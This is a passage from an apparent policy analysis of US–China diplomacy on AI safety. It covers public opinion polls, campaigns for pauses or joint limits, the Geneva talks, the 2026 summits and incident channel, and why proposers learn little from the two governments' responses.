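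Other polls also found widespread worry. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

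When a poll question about AI mentions other countries, the answers depend heavily on its wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". A Politico poll also mentioned a risk that the Fox question left out, that the United States might lose its lead by being careful. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that 63% of the Politico respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind.

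Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 and a second survey in April. In the April survey, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a representative sample of 2,000, shows that most Americans care about that lead.

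Some poll sponsors had a stake in the results. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers whose jobs AI threatens, paid for the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). American Compass, a think tank that has published its own plan for chip export controls, surveyed 1,000 people with YouGov and found that they saw China as a rival or adversary, not a potential partner.

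None of these results measures support for a joint limit. The trade-off questions concern an America that slows down at the risk of falling behind, and a joint limit is supposed to prevent it from falling behind. Someone who refuses to fall behind China might accept a cap that also binds China, or might assume that China would cheat. A Brookings survey from December 2026 came a little closer. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reported that Democrats favoured cooperation with China while Republicans wanted to keep the American advantage, but this finding was about relations in general.

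Campaigners therefore know that there is a large American audience for slowing AI down. They don't know whether there is one for a deal with Beijing, which may be one reason both the institute's campaigns left China out.

### Testing the publicity explanation

If publicity drives ambitious proposals, bold requests should get more coverage than modest ones. Nobody seems to have counted the coverage of comparable AI proposals, but the signature totals on the institute's letters are a rough substitute. In February 2024 the institute joined the Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter that asked governments for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. That letter has 2,672 signatures, less than a tenth as many as the 2023 letter. This fits the prediction, although the institute may have promoted the letters differently.

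A campaign can attract publicity without making an ambitious proposal. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which made headlines around the world even though it proposed no specific policy. A frightening claim endorsed by famous people may be enough to attract coverage.

The explanation also assumes that organisations need attention to raise money. That is doubtful for the Future of Life Institute, which received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. It was also spending money to get attention when it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. MIRI is less wealthy, but publishing a long treaty text with thresholds for chips and computing power is a poor way to get publicity.

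Confidential dialogues, such as Brookings' talks with Tsinghua, are even harder to explain by a desire for publicity. But the participants never asked for limits on frontier AI, so the talks mostly show that people will meet Chinese experts in private. Private requests for a binding limit would be better evidence that publicity isn't the motive. Altman told reporters that he had raised pacing with White House officials, so publicity could still have been a motive in his case.

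### Publicity as a method

Campaigners don't deny that they want publicity. Those who think the political will is missing, as Scher and colleagues do, have good reason to appeal to the public. Tegmark said in 2023 that politicians only had to listen to voters instead of lobbyists. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he argued that "unelected tech nerds" should not make decisions about superintelligence for everyone. He compared it with human cloning, a profitable technology that disgusted scientists and the public, who stigmatised and eventually banned it.

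Human cloning shows that stigma can restrain a technology without much international law, since the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. But no government thought that a rival with human clones would dominate the world, while many officials in Washington think that a rival with the best AI would. Public disgust at AI in America would not reassure them about China.

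Publicity has sometimes changed what governments would consider. The Reagan administration dismissed *Losing Ground*, Charles Murray's 1984 book on cutting welfare, as too extreme. The press discussed it at length anyway, and Bill Clinton later made welfare reform central to his re-election campaign. More recently, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely publicised first essay, according to Axios. Reading it did not commit him to anything, but few proposals for a hotline have probably reached anyone so senior.

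The closest precedent is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop building nuclear weapons, and the House of Representatives endorsed a mutual freeze the following year. Ronald Reagan never accepted a freeze, and historians still disagree about whether the movement helped move him towards the talks that produced the INF Treaty.

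## What the two governments said and did, and how much of it reaches proposers

Campaigners can count headlines and signatures more easily than they can find out what governments thought of a request. Few of them see official talks, so most rely on interviews, press conferences and readouts, the short summaries each government publishes after a meeting. Officials write readouts to suit their own side, so two accounts of the same meeting can differ in ways that matter to anyone drafting an agreement.

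### The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. Afterwards, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the two sides issued no joint statement and announced no projects or rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* pointed out in a comparison of the readouts. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, including the export controls on chips.

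The governments later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place. Americans such as Singer tend to blame Beijing for sending diplomats instead of technical experts. Geopolitechs reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America did lead the Chinese side, but that the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator also took part. The American side was also led by non-technical bodies, the White House National Security Council and the State Department.

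According to Geopolitechs, Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI safety and misuse, while Beijing treated AI much as it had once treated climate change, partly as a technical subject and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. From Beijing's point of view, export controls were therefore relevant to the talks. A Chinese official who hears about the dangers of AI from a government that is restricting China's access to chips may well wonder whether the Americans fear all AI or only Chinese AI.

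Proposers would need to know which explanation is right. If the wrong people attended, the governments can send specialists next time. But if Beijing sees looser chip controls as a condition for cooperating on safety, the specialists will run into the same dispute. The readouts don't show which explanation is right, because Beijing stated its objection without naming anything it would do in exchange for looser controls.

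### An American refusal and a Chinese organisation

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in restarting the talks. In July, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials presented the organisation as a way to share technology, especially with poorer countries, and to coordinate rules. They did not suggest that it should limit anyone's training runs, so it has little in common with the "IAEA for AI" that some proposers want.

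Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Five weeks later, Xi promoted the Chinese organisation to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea.

The organisation apparently existed by September 2026. According to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing on 28 September a foreign reporter called it recently founded. The reporter said that China had always wanted broad international rules for AI, while the United States wanted a narrow arrangement for safety warnings. The reporter added that the new US–China dialogue looked like the American version, and asked whether China was changing its position.

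The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. In November, after the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, his colleague Mao Ning objected to closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

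China's support for global governance is hard to test. Washington rejects global rules so firmly that Beijing has not had to say publicly whether it would accept a cap on training or foreign inspectors in its data centres. Bessent said in September that China would not pause. He may be right, but this was an American official's prediction. The Center for American Progress reasonably suggested that American officials ask China directly.

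### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Guo announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Geopolitechs found informal confirmation in two television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails and that he wanted some, but he also said it was hard to agree on them with a competitor and repeatedly mentioned the size of the American lead. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments can easily support that aim because it restrains terrorists and hackers without restricting their own companies.

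China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that AI came up again in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks. Four days later Xi met Trump at the White House. According to the official Chinese account in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths and stop guarding against each other. He wanted them to continue their dialogue, prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. According to the same account, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more.

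Trump said publicly that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) also reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

Besides the dialogue and the incident channel, the presidents agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained what would count as an AI incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what either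 should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, which is the kind of mistake the channel should prevent.

Before the third summit, each side described what it expected the dialogue to cover. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he wanted to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He added that both countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. On the Chinese side, the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) had published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* soon after the September summit, having spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators. The article suggested that the two sides first agree on a definition of serious risk, then settle which incidents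 to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. This last idea goes well beyond anything Bessent described. A hotline with penalties for failing to report would be a binding obligation, though it would not limit development.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026; Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi met Trump that afternoon and, according to the official account from China's state news agency, called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and ensure that the technology always stays under human control (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026).

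The evidence for an agreement on military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the pledge more narrowly, as covering major military operations, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Beijing may have agreed and chosen not to publicise it, but proposers who cite the pledge as a joint commitment are relying on the US account alone.

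| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Suggested topics | Testing before release; human judgment | Defining serious risk; rules for reporting incidents (state media) |
| Human control | No major military operation without a human | All AI should stay under human control |
| Global rules | Opposed if they could control or stifle AI | In favour, through the UN |
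| Chips | Tighter controls in November 2026 | Objected to the controls in Geneva |

The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a session of the talks could deal entirely with ordinary software failures. A campaigner who has asked for years that the two governments discuss superintelligence could easily misread the American name for the talks.

The chip controls that Washington tightened in the week of the Shenzhen summit also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will see a joint slowdown as a threat to safety, and more evidence that AI is dangerous might only strengthen his belief that the United States must stay ahead.

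### Whether the dialogue has met

The dialogue has met once, by China's count. A commerce ministry spokesman said that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the New York trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That may be why both governments referred to a "next" exchange when they announced the dialogue a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next exchange would be in November, while the White House said "by November".

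In October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. By early December neither government seems to have announced that the session had taken place.

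Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the conversations in Shenzhen as a meeting. They have been more open about trade. The new US–China Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The consultant George Chen told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and might build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

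The September session also shows how little control proposers have over an idea once governments take it up. Singer and Brookings had wanted technical specialists to run the talks. Instead, the first session took place as part of a trade negotiation. Specialists may have attended, but a dispute about chips is most likely to come up in trade talks.

### Five proposals that followed a refusal

If proposers were not hearing the governments' answers, their proposals would likely ignore official refusals. American officials gave three clear refusals: Kratsios rejected centralised control in September 2025, Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September 2026, and in Shenzhen on 19 November Trump opposed global regulation. The table covers five proposals made after at least one of these refusals.

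| Proposal | Latest refusal before it | How the author dealt with official unwillingness | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Kratsios | Admitted that the political will was missing | Halt to superintelligence, reached in stages |
| Center for American Progress, 10 September 2026 | Bessent | Quoted him | Talks on pacing; no treaty expected |
| Salib, 6 October 2026 | Bessent | Offered China better terms, backed by a threat | Mutual pacing deal |
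| Amodei's second essay, 30 November 2026 | Trump | Turned to domestic law | A wait before using new models to improve later ones |
| Lifland, 1 December 2026 | Trump | Wanted the United States to go first | US pause, then a negotiated slowdown |

None of the five proposals assumes that governments are ready to agree. The Center for American Progress responded most directly to a refusal, but it had only two days, which was enough time to add Bessent's words but probably not to redesign the proposal.

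Only Amodei clearly scaled back his request. Trump's speech may have had little to do with it, because Amodei had planned from the start to begin with companies and democracies. MIRI's position has hardly changed. In March 2023, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and MIRI's 2025 draft proposes much the same thing in far more detail. Lifland asked Washington not to wait for China, which went further than the pause Bessent had refused.

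The table leaves out anyone who heard the refusals and gave up, so it exaggerates how stubborn proposers are. Ten days after Bessent's remark, for instance, Gewirtz and Sheehan asked only for talks.

The refusals themselves help explain why proposals keep recurring. Each official gave a different reason, so a proposer can accept every refusal as sincere and still believe it applied to somebody else's plan. Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, which is a strong objection to the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues designed but barely applies to a deal between two governments. Bessent said China would not pause, an objection someone might hope to answer with better verification or a threat. Trump wanted to keep the American lead, and it is hard to see any design satisfying him unless it left China behind.

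### Why the answers teach so little

Confidentiality is the simplest explanation for how little reaches proposers. China's commerce ministry called the New York trade talks candid, in-depth and constructive, almost the same words that the two governments had used about the Geneva talks, which produced no results. If officials call every meeting constructive, outsiders can't tell which ones went well. The governments also haven't published a list of the safety measures that each proposed and the other rejected, which someone revising a proposal would most want to see.

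In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the risks raised and remedies favoured in more than 40 US and Chinese policy and company documents, which they read in the original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems, and the need to involve many different groups in governing AI.

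This is useful for choosing a topic for talks, and it supports the modest proposals best, because two governments that both want reliable systems have something to discuss. But a shared concern doesn't show what either government would give up. Both can write that AI should be transparent while disagreeing about who gets to look inside it. Policy documents also go out of date. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, so any overlap between Chinese and Biden-era policy may no longer exist.

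Chinese scientists are another source, tempting because they speak to foreigners. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, has warned against treating these scientists' views as the state's. Andrew Yao signed both the red lines and the statement against superintelligence, but that did not make either one Chinese policy. Similarly, the apparently unanimous advice of Chinese experts did not persuade Beijing to enter official nuclear talks.

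Chinese officials could make the same mistake about Americans. An official who mistook the AI companies' September endorsements of slower development for US government policy would have concluded that Washington was ready to make a deal.

If Li is right that Track II researchers and the specialists who brief Congress work separately, each group should know little about the other's arguments. Founders Pledge seems to have seen such a gap, since it paid for both the National Academies forum and briefings for officials.

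But Li's two worlds overlap more than his phrase suggests. MacCarthy and Schonander were answering McGuire's case for tight export controls, and Edelman and Kahl were officials before they joined Track II. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation in Geneva, later went to work for Anthropic, so Amodei could ask him what the Chinese delegation had said.

Officials also contradict themselves. In one interview in May, Trump said he wanted guardrails but doubted that competitors could agree on them. In September, according to the Chinese account, he called for more cooperation on AI, while American reporters described him as reluctant. Xi asks for human control of AI but has not said what China would stop doing to secure it. Hopeful and sceptical readers can each find a sincere statement by a president that supports their view. If the official record were clearer, some of these proposals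 would probably disappear, and the rest would have to address specific objections.

### Evidence that proposers do hear

If proposals are ambitious because little government feedback reaches proposers, people with government experience should ask for less. Many do, including Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden. The former negotiators in Kimmel's survey also expected less. McGuire and Altman are exceptions. McGuire knows the official positions well and still wants mutual limits, and Altman has discussed pacing with White House officials. For these two, at least, ignorance of Washington's views is a poor explanation for their proposals.

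MacCarthy and Schonander's July plan for Brookings narrowed the agenda in light of the Geneva talks, which shows that proposers can learn from a failure. They had specifics to learn from because several accounts of the talks described who came and what they argued about. There has never been a negotiation over a cap on training, so proposers have no comparable account of one.

Officials sometimes explain their positions to proposers in person. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs one of the Track II dialogues. He described the testing exchange and alert channel, which were the modest measures outsiders had requested most often. He may have taken these ideas from outsiders, or they may be what anyone would try first. Either way, his audience heard that the US government was willing to do some of what outsiders had been asking for.

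Some people will conclude that modest requests work and ambitious ones don't, but others will treat each modest success as a reason to ask for the next step. After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian told its readers that a policy window was open and that both sides were willing. Two months after the governments agreed on the incident channel, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that it was a good first step. Because reporting only helps after something has gone wrong, he proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.
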